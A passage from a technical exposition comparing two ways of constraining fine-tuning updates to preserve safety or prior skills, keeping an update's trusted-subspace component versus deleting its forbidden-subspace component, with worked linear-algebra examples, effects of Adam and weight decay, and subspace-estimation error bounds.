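(shared dimensions) − (unclassified dimensions) = k + m − n.

If T and F are ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, at least 4,076 dimensions are unclassified. Rotating T or F cannot lower this minimum, which falls only if one of them is enlarged. Each dimension they share adds one more unclassified dimension.

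### Updates that both rules treat alike

The **agreement set** contains every update for which the two rules give the same result. It consists of all sums y + z, where y lies in T and is perpendicular to F, and z lies in F and is perpendicular to T.

To prove this, suppose the two results are equal and call their common value y. Since y = P_T x, it lies in T, and since y = x − P_F x, it is perpendicular to F. The rest of the update is z = x − y. This equals P_F x, so it lies in F, and it also equals x − P_T x, so it is perpendicular to T. Conversely, if x = y + z for any such y and z, both rules keep y and delete z. Böttcher and Spitkovsky give a general formula for the vectors that a combination of two projectors sends to zero, and it leads to the same set of updates.

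In the first section's example, T was the first axis of three-dimensional space and F was the second. The two operations give the same result exactly when the update lies in the plane of those two axes. For example, both turn (3, 2, 0) into (3, 0, 0).

A small change in angle can eliminate exact agreement while leaving the two results close. If F tilts one degree towards T, to an angle of 89 degrees, no direction in T is perpendicular to F, and the agreement set shrinks from a plane to the zero vector. But for (3, 2, 0), the results differ by only cos 89° times the length of the update, or 1.7% of it. Subspaces estimated from data will almost never be at exactly 90 degrees unless the method forces them to be perpendicular. For two estimated subspaces of equal dimension, the operations will therefore usually agree exactly on no update except zero. If F has more dimensions than T, some exact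 agreement always remains. With 15 forbidden dimensions and ten trusted ones, at least five forbidden dimensions are perpendicular to T, and both operations remove them.

For a safety method, approximate agreement on the updates that training produces is the more useful goal.

### The size of the discrepancy for one update

To calculate the discrepancy for a particular update, split x into its parts in the perpendicular pieces. D maps each piece into itself, so the parts of Dx are also perpendicular to one another and their squared lengths add up. Let Eᵢ be the squared length, or energy, of the part of x in the plane with principal angle θᵢ. Then

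‖Dx‖² = Σ cos²θᵢ Eᵢ + E_shared + E_unclassified.

The sum covers all the planes, and any energy in the agreement set contributes nothing.

For example, let T be the line through (1, 0, 0), let F be the line through (cos 80°, sin 80°, 0), and let x = (1, 1, 1).

| | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original update | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After restriction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After removal | 0.799 | −0.141 | 1 |
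| Discrepancy | 0.201 | 0.141 | −1 |

The squared discrepancy is 0.040 + 0.020 + 1 = 1.060. The formula gives the same number. T and F both lie in the plane of the first two axes, where the update has an energy of 2, and multiplying this by cos² 80°, which is 0.030, gives 0.060. The third axis is unclassified, so it contributes its full energy of 1.

The discrepancy has length 1.03 and the update has length 1.73, so the relative difference is 59%. Making T and F exactly perpendicular would reduce the squared discrepancy only from 1.060 to 1. If the update's third entry were zero, the squared discrepancy would be 0.060 and the relative difference 17%.

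Because T and F overlap slightly, removal cuts the trusted entry from 1 to about 0.8, while restriction leaves (1, 0, 0), which still has a component of 0.174 along the forbidden direction. Removal always leaves an update with no forbidden component, but restriction guarantees this only if T is perpendicular to F.

There is another way to get the same total. Simon studies two projectors P and Q through the matrices A = P − Q and B = I − P − Q, which satisfy A² + B² = I. With P = P_T and Q = P_F, B is −D. The identity then becomes

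‖Dx‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖P_T x − P_F x‖².

The two rules agree exactly when the trusted part of the update minus the forbidden part is as long as the whole update. In the example, P_T x − P_F x is (0.799, −1.141, 0), with a squared length of 1.940. The whole update has a squared length of 3, which is 1.060 more, so the rules give different results.

### Separation and coverage

The formula gives two conditions for a small discrepancy: T and F must be well separated, and the update must have high coverage.

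Suppose that T and F share no direction, that their smallest angle is θ₁, and that the coverage is c. A share 1 − c of the update's energy is unclassified, and all of it counts towards the squared discrepancy. The remaining share c lies in the planes or in the agreement set, where D multiplies energy by at most cos²θ₁. Therefore

‖Dx‖² / ‖x‖² ≤ c cos²θ₁ + 1 − c.

The right-hand side equals 1 − c sin²θ₁, so the bound is small only if c and sin²θ₁ are both close to 1. Taking the square root gives the largest possible relative difference:

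| Coverage | Smallest angle 60° | Smallest angle 80° | Smallest angle 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| 99% | 51% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 54% | 28% | 22% |
| 50% | 79% | 72% | 71% |

At 95% coverage and 80 degrees, the squared relative difference is at most 0.95 × 0.030 + 0.05 = 0.079, so the relative difference is at most about 28%. Most of this bound comes from the 5% of energy outside the span. Even if T and F were perpendicular, the relative difference would be about 22%, the square root of 0.05.

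The bound guarantees a difference below 10% only if coverage exceeds 99% and the smallest angle exceeds 84.3 degrees. Coverage of 99.5% and an angle of 86 degrees would be enough, but barely exceeding both limits would not, because the two contributions add up.

Separation depends only on the two subspaces, so researchers can measure it once they have chosen T and F. Coverage depends on the update, so it may be high early in training and fall if the model later begins to learn something new.

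The bound can greatly overestimate the difference when the smallest angle belongs to a plane that contains little of the update's energy. Suppose coverage is 100% and 1% of the energy lies in a plane with an angle of 10 degrees, while the other 99% lies in planes with angles of 85 degrees. The bound allows a relative difference of 98%, but the exact formula gives 13%. Calculating the exact difference is therefore better when the update is available, while the bound is useful for judging a pair of subspaces in advance.

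Both the bound and the exact formula measure the difference relative to the original update. If most of that update is forbidden, a modest difference can be large compared with what remains. Let T be the first axis, F the second and x = (0.30, 0.93, 0.22). The coverage is about 95% and the relative difference is 22%. Restriction leaves only the 0.30, while removal also leaves the unclassified 0.22. After removal, the update would therefore move almost three-quarters as far in a direction that nobody has checked as in the trusted direction.

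### Concentrated and spread-out updates

For the same two subspaces, the two operations can give nearly equal results on one update and almost opposite results on another. For example, if T and F each have ten dimensions in a space of 4,096, and the smallest angle between them is 80 degrees, together they span 20 dimensions, about 0.5% of the total.

An update that has 95% of its energy in those 20 dimensions meets the conditions above, so the two results differ by at most 28% of its length. An update in a random direction has an average coverage equal to the span's share of the dimensions, 0.5%, like the random vectors in the previous section, so the two results differ by about 99.8% of the update's length.

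Better separation would hardly help with such an update. For a random direction, the average squared relative discrepancy is the average of the squared eigenvalues of D, which works out as

1 − (k + m)/n + 2‖M‖_F²/n,

where ‖M‖_F² is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles. For two ten-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, this is 99.5% if they are perpendicular and 100% if they are identical.

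The overlap matters much more in small spaces, although pairs with the same average discrepancy can still have very different ranges. The previous section compared three pairs of planes in four dimensions, all with a mode subspace overlap of 0.5, and this formula gives an average squared discrepancy of 0.5 for all three. The relative difference is always 71% for the pair with two angles of 45 degrees, but it ranges from 60% to 80% for the pair with angles of 36.9 and 53.1 degrees, and from zero to 100% for the pair that shares a line.

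A concentrated update has high coverage only if T and F contain the directions in which it is concentrated. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction in Linear Time* (2017) studies keeping k randomly chosen entries of a vector with d entries and deleting the rest. For every vector, this keeps exactly k/d of the energy on average. To guarantee that a single random choice comes close to this average, the paper assumes that no entry holds too large a share of the energy. If one entry holds all of it, a random choice of 20 entries out of 4,096 keeps everything about once in 205 attempts and nothing the rest of the time. Similarly, a rank-one update is as concentrated as an update can be, but its coverage is zero if it is perpendicular to both T and F.

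Real updates lie between the two extremes. The formula for ‖Dx‖² applies to every column of an update matrix, so coverage has the same meaning there. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that the leading singular direction of a supervised fine-tuning update held 4.2% of its energy. This was 6.6 times the share in pure noise, measured as the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. No later singular direction holds more energy than the leading one, so 20 directions could cover at most 84% of such an update's energy. With ten trusted and ten forbidden directions, the two results would differ by at least 40% of the update's length, however the directions were chosen.

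Reinforcement learning can produce a similar pattern. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the largest singular value of the weight change is clearly larger than the others, but its direction does not hold most of the energy. The paper proposes that the weaker directions are responsible for safety and robustness, among other things. If so, a small unclassified remainder could affect a model's behaviour more than its share of the energy suggests.

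The source of the directions can matter as much as their number. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) compared two equal-sized blocks of singular directions on a reinforcement learning update to a DeepSeek model. Directions from the model's full weights captured 7.0% of the update's energy, while directions from a weight change captured 63.8%. If T and F together captured those shares, restriction and removal would differ by at least 96% of the update's length in the first case and at least 60% in the second.

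## Does the result survive weight matrices, other measures of distance and real optimisers?

The agreement theorem assumes that an update is one long vector, that angles are measured with the ordinary inner product, and that the projected update reaches the weights unchanged. In practice, most updates are matrices, other inner products can be more meaningful, and optimisers alter a gradient before applying it. The theorem still holds in these settings, but only if a method takes the complement in the right space, uses the same inner product throughout and projects the step that actually changes the weights.

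### Projecting a matrix on one side

A weight matrix W turns a layer's input z into the output Wz. An update X changes that output by Xz, so the columns of X lie in the output space and its rows in the input space. Multiplying X by a projector on the left limits which outputs the update can affect, while multiplying on the right limits which inputs it responds to.

If a method projects on one side only, the theorem carries over directly, because the projector acts on each column or row separately.

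*OPLoRA* (Xiong and Xie, 2025) presents a version of LoRA that aims to preserve the leading singular directions of the original weights. Xiong and Xie point out that projecting updates on only one side does not guarantee this. Let W have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so that it sends its leading singular direction, (1, 0), to (3, 0). An update with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) adds nothing to the first output, so an output-side projection does not change it. But the new matrix sends (1, 0) to (3, 1), and its largest singular value rises from 3 to 3.18. Xiong and Xie prove that projecting on both sides keeps the protected singular values and vectors exactly as they were.

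### Four blocks

Suppose that each side has its own trusted subspace, with projectors P_L for outputs and P_R for inputs, and that all perpendicular directions are untrusted. With Q_L = I − P_L and Q_R = I − P_R, every update splits into four blocks:

X = P_L X P_R + P_L X Q_R + Q_L X P_R + Q_L X Q_R.

The first block is trusted on both sides, the two mixed blocks in the middle on one side only, and the last on neither. The blocks are perpendicular to one another, so their squared lengths add up.

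If the first axis is the trusted direction on both sides, the blocks of a 2 × 2 matrix are simply its four entries:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original update | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |
| Keep only the block trusted on both sides | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Remove only the block untrusted on both sides | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |

The two results differ by the mixed entries, 1 and 2, even though the trusted and untrusted directions are exact complements on each side. The relative difference is √(5/30), or 41%.

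This is consistent with the theorem, because in the space of all matrices the complement of the first block is the other three blocks together, not just the last one.

The mixed blocks can be much larger than the trusted one. If a tenth of the directions are trusted on each side, the trusted block has 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the dimensions of the matrix space, the forbidden block has 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the mixed blocks have the remaining 18%. Restriction therefore keeps 1% of the dimensions, while removal keeps 19%.

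Two methods for preventing forgetting protect the leading singular directions of W, but one restricts updates to trusted directions and the other removes forbidden ones. Xiong and Xie keep only the block that avoids the protected directions on both sides. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2025) deletes only the block that is protected on both sides. The update with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) lies in a block protected on only one side, so the second method lets it through and the leading singular value changes.

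*Towards Continual Learning* compares the two methods, each with its published settings, after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on four domains. The model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 81.0 to 63.1 with Xiong and Xie's method and to 54.9 with Nayak and colleagues' method. The difference in the mixed blocks would suggest this order, but the methods also differ in how many directions they protect and how they train, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixed blocks.

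Other methods choose the directions from safety training. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) builds both projectors from the alignment delta, using enough directions to capture 95% of its energy. It then leaves the first block unchanged and shrinks the other three.

If the trusted and forbidden subspaces on each side are not complements, the previous section's formula still applies in the matrix space, but the angles change. The inner product of two rank-one updates uvᵀ and abᵀ is (uᵀa)(vᵀb), so the cosines on the two sides multiply. If two lines are 60 degrees apart on both the output and input sides, their cosine in the matrix space is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is an angle of 75.5 degrees.

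Two-sided blocks are therefore better separated, but they cover less of the space. In the earlier example, ten trusted and ten forbidden directions out of 4,096 covered about 0.5% of it. If each side of the matrix has ten trusted and ten forbidden directions, all perpendicular, the trusted and forbidden blocks have 100 dimensions each out of 16.8 million, and together they cover 0.0012%.

### Perpendicular in what sense?

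Whether two updates u and v are perpendicular depends on the inner product. This can be the ordinary one, uᵀv, or a weighted one, uᵀHv, where H is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector v a positive squared length vᵀHv.

Let F be the line through (1, 1). Its ordinary complement is the line through (1, −1). If H weights the second coordinate by 4, the inner product of (1, 1) and (a, b) is a + 4b, so the complement is the line through (4, −1), about 31 degrees from the ordinary complement. Removing F from the update (5, 0) gives (2.5, −2.5) with the ordinary inner product and (4, −1) with the weighted one.

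The results of the previous section hold for any H, as long as the same H defines the lengths, the complement and both projectors. Restriction and removal can disagree if one H defines the complement T and another defines the projectors. For example, the lines through (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in the ordinary sense, but the weighted angle between them is only 53 degrees (cosine 0.6). With weighted projectors, restricting (5, 0) to the line through (1, −1) gives (1, −1), while removing its component along (1, 1) gives (4, −1). The two results differ by (3, 0), a difference 60% as long as the original update.

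The ordinary inner product also depends on the units of the weights. If a programmer stored the second weight at twice its value and adjusted the code to match, the model would compute the same function. But directions that are perpendicular under the ordinary inner product in the new units would be perpendicular under a weighted inner product in the old ones.

### Measuring an update by its effects

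The **Fisher information matrix** provides an inner product that doesn't depend on such choices, because it measures how much an update changes the model's predictions. To estimate it, researchers sample outputs from the model, take the gradient g of each output's log-probability with respect to the weights, and average the matrices ggᵀ. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that a small update v changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½vᵀHv, where H is the Fisher matrix. KL divergence is a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

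Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, apply the same approximation to safety. They calculate the Fisher matrix H on examples of a desired behaviour, such as refusal. If the model is already optimal for that behaviour, a small update v damages that behaviour by about ½vᵀHv. They define the sensitive subspace as the span of the leading eigenvectors of H and project onto it in the ordinary way.

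For that subspace, the ordinary and Fisher complements are the same. If e is an eigenvector of H with a positive eigenvalue λ, then eᵀHv = λeᵀv, which is zero exactly when eᵀv is zero. For a forbidden direction from another source, such as a fine-tuning update, the two complements generally differ.

The full Fisher matrix for a model with 175 billion weights would have about 3 × 10²² entries. For a single layer, the **activation covariance** C = ZZᵀ is easier to compute, where the columns of Z are the layer's inputs on a chosen set of prompts. An update X changes the layer's outputs on those prompts by XZ, whose squared length is the sum of xCxᵀ over the rows x of X. C therefore defines an inner product on the input side. If C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, changing a weight on the first input by 0.1 alters the outputs as much as changing a weight on the second by 1.

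C assigns zero length to input directions that the prompts never use. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to leave a layer's outputs on harmful prompts unchanged. The covariance is also related to the Fisher matrix. A common approximation to that matrix, which Garg and colleagues describe, combines the activation covariance on the input side with the gradient covariance on the output side.

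There is some evidence that the choice of inner product matters in practice. Garg and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of image-recognition tasks, removing from the updates directions that mattered for earlier tasks. Their Fisher-based method had higher average accuracy than ordinary removal on four of five benchmarks.

However, the matrix in their formula is not always a projector. For a single weight with a Fisher value of 4 on the new task, it multiplies the gradient by −3 instead of setting it to zero. The experiments therefore support using Fisher information in some form, but they don't test a clean change of inner product.

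### Oblique projectors

A weighted projector is usually **oblique**, meaning that the part it deletes is not perpendicular, in the ordinary sense, to the part it keeps. You can also build an oblique projector from T and F if they share only the zero vector and together span the space. Every update then splits in exactly one way into a part in T and a part in F, and the projector keeps the part in T.

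With this split, keeping the trusted part and deleting the forbidden part are the same operation, whatever the angle between T and F. For example, let T be the line through (4, −1) and F the line through (1, 1). The update (5, 0) is (4, −1) + (1, 1), so both rules give (4, −1). With ordinary orthogonal projectors, restriction gives about (4.71, −1.18) and removal gives (2.5, −2.5).

The disadvantage is that an oblique projector can make an update longer. If the smallest angle between T and F is θ, it can multiply the length of the update, and of any error in it, by up to 1/sin θ, which is 1.2 at 59 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees. The projected update can also keep an ordinary component along F, as (4, −1) does.

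An oblique projector is the right choice if a weighted inner product measures the effect that matters, or if researchers trust all movement in T, even when it partly overlaps F. But it is unsuitable if any ordinary component along F causes harm.

When a forbidden direction a is the gradient of a harm score, the choice of inner product doesn't affect which updates are allowed. A small update x changes the score by aᵀx to first order, so the allowed updates are those with aᵀx = 0. The inner product determines only which of these is nearest to the original update. For a = (1, 1) and x = (5, 0), the nearest is (2.5, −2.5) in ordinary distance and (1, −1) if the second coordinate has a weight of 4. The second result comes from an oblique projector, but it still has no component along (1, 1).

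### How Adam changes a projected gradient

Plain gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one step size, so projecting the gradient and projecting the step give the same update. Language-model training usually uses Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight. For each weight, it keeps running averages m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient. The step is −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

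Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a different number, which can reintroduce a component along F after projection has removed it. Suppose F is the line through (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1). If earlier gradients for the second weight were twice as large as those for the first, Adam halves the second entry relative to the first. The result is (1, −0.5), whose component along F is (0.25, 0.25), or 10% of the energy.

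Garg and colleagues mention a similar problem with Fisher information. An earlier method removed old gradients in the ordinary sense and then multiplied the result by the inverse Fisher matrix, and its performance fell.

Adam can also cancel a partial removal, which deletes only a fraction α of the protected component. If the protected direction is a single weight, partial removal multiplies that weight's gradient by 1 − α. Once the averages have adjusted, m and √v are both smaller by this factor, so it cancels when Adam divides m by √v. The weight then moves as far as it would without protection.

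Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) predict in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* that the effective learning rate along protected directions rises by a factor of 1/(1 − α). The formula is exact only for directions that line up with individual weights, but with α = 0.5 on a 256-million-parameter language model, they measured a factor of 2.14, close to the predicted 2.

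Their remedy is to calculate the average m from the projected gradient and the average v from the original one. They trained the model on eight text domains in sequence and measured how much it forgot. The score, where lower is better, was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 when both averages used the projected gradient, and 9.1 with the remedy.

The remedy was less reliable on a harder sequence, in which new gradients overlapped more with the protected directions. With a fixed α, it scored 14.1, worse than the 13.2 without protection. Reducing α automatically when the overlap was high lowered the score to 9.4. The remedy corrects the size of the step, but Adam still divides each entry separately, so the step can leave the allowed subspace.

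### Momentum and weight decay

The average m also gives Adam **momentum**, because it carries earlier gradients into later steps. Momentum alone adds no forbidden component if the same projector has acted on every gradient since training began, because a weighted sum of vectors in a subspace stays in that subspace. If the projection starts or changes partway through, m still contains forbidden components from earlier steps. With the usual decay factor of 0.9, 35% of such a component remains after ten steps and 1% after 44. In gradient descent with momentum but without Adam's division, the leftover movement adds up to 9η times the original component.

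Hu, Yu and colleagues also tested that simpler optimiser. Their method beat ordinary gradient projection by 0.9 points, compared with 1.9 points under Adam. They attribute the remaining advantage to momentum.

**Weight decay** shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, applies this decay separately from the gradient, so projecting the gradient has no effect on it. The decay acts along the current weight vector, which usually has some component in any given subspace. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the weights shrink by about 0.5% over 10,000 steps. This might be harmless or even useful along a forbidden direction, but along a protected one it slowly weakens the behaviour that the method should preserve.

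### Projecting the gradient or the final step

A method can avoid all these leaks by letting the optimiser propose a complete step, including momentum and weight decay, and then projecting the difference between the proposed weights and the current ones. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) takes this approach. It reports that earlier projection methods had used plain gradient descent, and that with Adam they forgot earlier games while learning three in sequence. Projecting Adam's output instead gave much better results in the paper's reinforcement-learning experiments.

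The most direct comparison is a small experiment in *Towards Continual Learning*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 Adam steps on eight easy completions, such as the capital of France. They protected the leading 99% of singular directions and allowed only the block outside them on both sides. Every version learned the completions almost perfectly. The researchers then measured the increase in loss on four unrelated sentences:

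| What the method projects | Weight change in protected directions | Increase in loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and the final step | 0% | 3.28 |
| The final step | 0% | 0.13 |

The 98% is not very surprising, because the allowed block of a square matrix has only 0.01% of the dimensions and almost any unconstrained update would fall mostly outside it. The 69% is more informative, because it shows that Adam moved most of a fully projected gradient's effect back into the protected directions.

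Projecting both the gradient and the step stopped the leak but did more damage than projecting the gradient alone. The paper attributes the extra damage to step size. When Adam receives only the projected gradient, v is too small, so the division makes the allowed movement too large. The leak follows from the arithmetic, but eight training examples and four test sentences are too few to show how large these effects would be in ordinary fine-tuning.

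A larger comparison gave a similar result. Xiong and Xie's method builds the projectors into the update, P_L BA P_R, so no optimiser can push it into the protected directions. *Towards Continual Learning* compares this with projecting the final step of full fine-tuning. Both methods protected 99% of the directions. Across the four domains, the average general score was about 73 for Xiong and Xie's method and 79.6 for the projected step, compared with 81.0 before training. Accuracy on the new tasks was similar. Part of the gap may come from BA's low rank, a restriction the other method doesn't have.

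Projecting the final step is also cheap. On Qwen3-8B it added an estimated 26 milliseconds to a training step of 1.73 seconds.

But removing F from the optimiser's step doesn't guarantee that the step will lower the training loss. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), Adam halves the second entry, and F is the line through (1, 1). With a learning rate of 1, Adam proposes the step (−3, −2), and removing F leaves (−0.5, 0.5). To first order, the loss rises by 3 × (−0.5) + 4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

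An oblique projector solves this problem. If the inner product weights each coordinate by the inverse of Adam's scaling (here 1 and 2), the nearest step with no component along (1, 1) is (⅓, −⅓), which lowers the loss by ⅓. The ordinary projection evidently caused no serious trouble in the experiment with eight completions, since the model still learned the task.

### Masks on individual weights

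These complications largely disappear when T and F are complementary sets of individual weights. Restriction keeps the update's entries in T and removal sets those in F to zero, so both apply the same mask. Every entry of a matrix belongs to exactly one set, so there are no mixed blocks. The sets also remain perpendicular under any inner product that only scales each coordinate separately, such as the diagonal approximation to the Fisher matrix that Garg and colleagues use.

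With Adam too, masking the gradient, masking the step and training only the weights in T all produce the same model. If a weight's gradient has been zero from the start, its running averages m and v stay at zero and the weight doesn't move. The other weights take the same steps in all three cases, because their averages depend only on their own gradients. This is true of any optimiser that updates each coordinate separately, provided that it starts without leftover momentum and that weight decay skips the frozen weights.

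Some common training settings break this rule. Gradient clipping shortens the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1 and a gradient of (3, 4), masking the second entry before clipping gives (1, 0), while masking it afterwards gives (0.6, 0). AdaFactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, estimates v from row and column averages, so masking some entries can change the steps for others.

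Assigning separate weights to each task is an established way to prevent forgetting. Nayak and colleagues say it prevents interference effectively but scales poorly as tasks accumulate. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that one method of this kind performed significantly better than one based on orthogonal projection. It also states that perpendicular gradients do not guarantee perpendicular weight changes, but a comparison of two methods can't show that this caused the difference in performance.

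Masks make sense for safety only if safe behaviour depends on identifiable weights. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, destroyed its safe behaviour. *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs* (2025) combines a mask with a projection for models that handle both images and text. The method restores selected weights from the previous model, then removes the component of the update along the old weights. The projection again depends on the choice of inner product.

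A mask can also block far more than the forbidden direction. If that direction is (1, 1), freezing only the second weight still allows updates such as (1, 0), which have a component along (1, 1). Freezing both weights removes that component but also blocks (1, −1), which may be harmless. If the forbidden direction were spread evenly over 4,096 weights, a mask would have to freeze all of them.

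## How far can the answer be trusted when the subspaces are estimated?

The calculations so far treat T and F as known. In practice, researchers estimate them, so the angles between them and the discrepancy for an update are estimates too.

These subspaces are often estimated from limited data. Nadaf built the persona subspace for each subject area from 12 pairs of contrasting descriptions of a speaker. Deng and colleagues take their trusted directions from a small number of training steps on clean data, and each step's gradient is noisy because a batch contains only a few examples. The alignment delta that Ponkshe and colleagues use is an exact difference between two sets of weights, but safety training with other examples or another random seed would have produced a different delta.

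We can write all these cases as Â = A + E, where Â is the matrix researchers have, A is the matrix that unlimited data would give, and E is the error. Researchers take the leading directions of Â and hope they are close to those of A.

With too few samples, a direction can look safe only because none of the samples use it. *DNAlign* (2026) projects onto a null space, the set of directions that a sample of data does not use, in a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions. With 1,000 samples, at least 3,096 directions would appear unused, even if the model uses them on other inputs. The paper found that small samples were severely unstable. The approximation error was 0.0105 with 5,000 samples, 0.0094 with 20,000 and 0.0100 with 50,000, so adding data beyond 5,000 samples made little difference.

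### Why the spectral gap matters

Suppose first that A is symmetric, like a covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. If T is the span of the first k eigenvectors, its **spectral gap** is λ_k − λ_{k+1}, the difference between the smallest eigenvalue associated with T and the largest of the rest.

Let u be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, and û an eigenvector of Â with eigenvalue λ̂. Since E = Â − A,

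ûᵀEu = ûᵀÂu − ûᵀAu = (λ̂ − λ)ûᵀu.

If u belongs to the true T and û lies outside the estimated T, ûᵀu would be zero with an exact estimate. The equation shows that ûᵀu equals the error between the two directions, ûᵀEu, divided by the difference between their eigenvalues. The same error therefore makes ûᵀu much larger when the eigenvalues are close together.

### The classical bounds

The bounds measure E by either its operator norm ‖E‖ or its Frobenius norm ‖E‖_F. The operator norm is the largest singular value of E, which is the most that E can stretch a vector of length one. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of E.

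Davis and Kahan (1969), in *Some new bounds on perturbation of subspaces*, announced results on this problem and published the full theorem in 1970. For the k leading eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, it requires δ = λ_k − λ̂_{k+1} to be positive. The largest principal angle θ between the true and estimated subspaces then satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ.

Wedin extended the theorem to singular vectors in 1972, so it also covers nonsymmetric and rectangular matrices. The gap becomes the difference between a true singular value and the next estimated one, σ_k − σ̂_{k+1}, and a single bound covers both the input and output subspaces.

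Both gaps mix true and estimated values, which makes them awkward to use. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that needs only the true gap. They bound the chordal distance between the true and estimated subspaces by

2 min(√k ‖E‖, ‖E‖_F) / (λ_k − λ_{k+1}).

The choice of norm can matter a lot. For random noise in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, ‖E‖_F is about 32 times ‖E‖, while √k is only 3.2 for a ten-dimensional subspace.

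For the largest angle alone, *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states the bound as sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}). This follows from the Davis–Kahan theorem. By Weyl's inequality, an error E moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖. If ‖E‖ is less than half the true gap, δ is therefore more than half the true gap, which gives the factor of 2. Otherwise, the bound is at least 1 and every sine satisfies it. The same argument works with A and Â swapped, so the bound also holds with the measured gap, which researchers can calculate.

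For example, let A have 5 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its leading direction is the first axis. A symmetric error E puts 0.6 in both off-diagonal positions, while a one-sided error puts 0.6 only in the lower left. In both cases ‖E‖ = 0.6.

| Bound | Error | Gap in the bound | Bound on the sine | Actual sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis–Kahan | symmetric | 5 − 1.88 | 0.193 | 0.189 |
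| Yu, Wang and Samworth | symmetric | 5 − 2 | 0.40 | 0.189 |
| Wedin | one-sided | 5 − 1.98 | 0.20 | 0.14 (outputs), 0.06 (inputs) |
| Yu, Wang and Samworth, singular vectors | one-sided | 25 − 4 | 0.61 | 0.14 (outputs), 0.06 (inputs) |

The bound in the last row is so loose because it uses squared singular values in the gap and multiplies the error by 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖), which is 21.2 here.

Saving computation also weakens the bound. *A Subsampled Davis-Kahan Bound for Large-Scale Eigenspace Estimation* (Qing, 2026) estimates the leading directions of a noisy low-rank matrix from a random share α of its columns. The bound grows by a factor of √(2/α), so using a quarter of the columns makes it 2.8 times as large.

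### A 90-degree turn from a tiny error

When the gap is very small, a tiny error can replace the leading direction with a perpendicular one. Yu and colleagues give an example of this kind that works at any scale. Let A be a diagonal matrix with entries 1.0001 and 1, and let the error subtract 0.00006 from the first entry and add 0.00006 to the second. The entries become 1.00004 and 1.00006, so the leading direction moves from the first axis to the second.

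If this direction were T, restricting the update (3, 4) should give (3, 0) but would give (0, 4). The bound here is 2 × 0.00006/0.0001 = 1.2, which is a warning because a bound above 1 guarantees nothing.

*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a similar example with a 45-degree turn, which is the same however small the error.

Keeping both directions would solve the problem, because projection depends only on the plane they span. If a third eigenvalue is 0.2, the gap below the first two is 0.8, and the same error can tilt that plane by an angle whose sine is at most 0.00015. *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that a leading subspace can be stable even when the nearly tied vectors inside it are not.

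### Carrying the errors into the discrepancy

Let e_T be the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated T, and define e_F the same way for F. Suppose each estimate has the same dimension as the true subspace. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* proves that e_T then equals the operator norm of P̂_T − P_T, where P̂_T is the projector onto the estimated T. The same holds for F.

Using estimated projectors changes the discrepancy matrix D = P_T + P_F − I by (P̂_T − P_T) + (P̂_F − P_F), so its operator norm changes by at most e_T + e_F. The estimated relative difference between the two operations is therefore off by at most e_T + e_F for any update.

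The same limit applies to each cosine. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of P_T P_F, apart from extra zeros. The error in this product is

P̂_T P̂_F − P_T P_F = (P̂_T − P_T)P̂_F + P_T(P̂_F − P_F).

Multiplying by a projector never makes a vector longer, so the operator norm of the right-hand side is at most e_T + e_F. By Weyl's inequality for singular values, each cosine therefore changes by at most e_T + e_F.

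For example, suppose the measured smallest angle is 80 degrees, with e_T = 0.05 and e_F = 0.10. The measured cosine is 0.174, so the true cosine is between 0.024 and 0.324, and the true angle is between 71 and 89 degrees. The measured relative difference is 17%, but the true difference could be anywhere from 2% to 32%.

If a method estimates T and defines F as its complement, restriction and removal give exactly the same result for every update, however bad the estimate is. That result can differ from the correct one by up to e_T times the length of the update, so agreement between the two operations is not evidence that the subspaces are right.

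### How each operation fails

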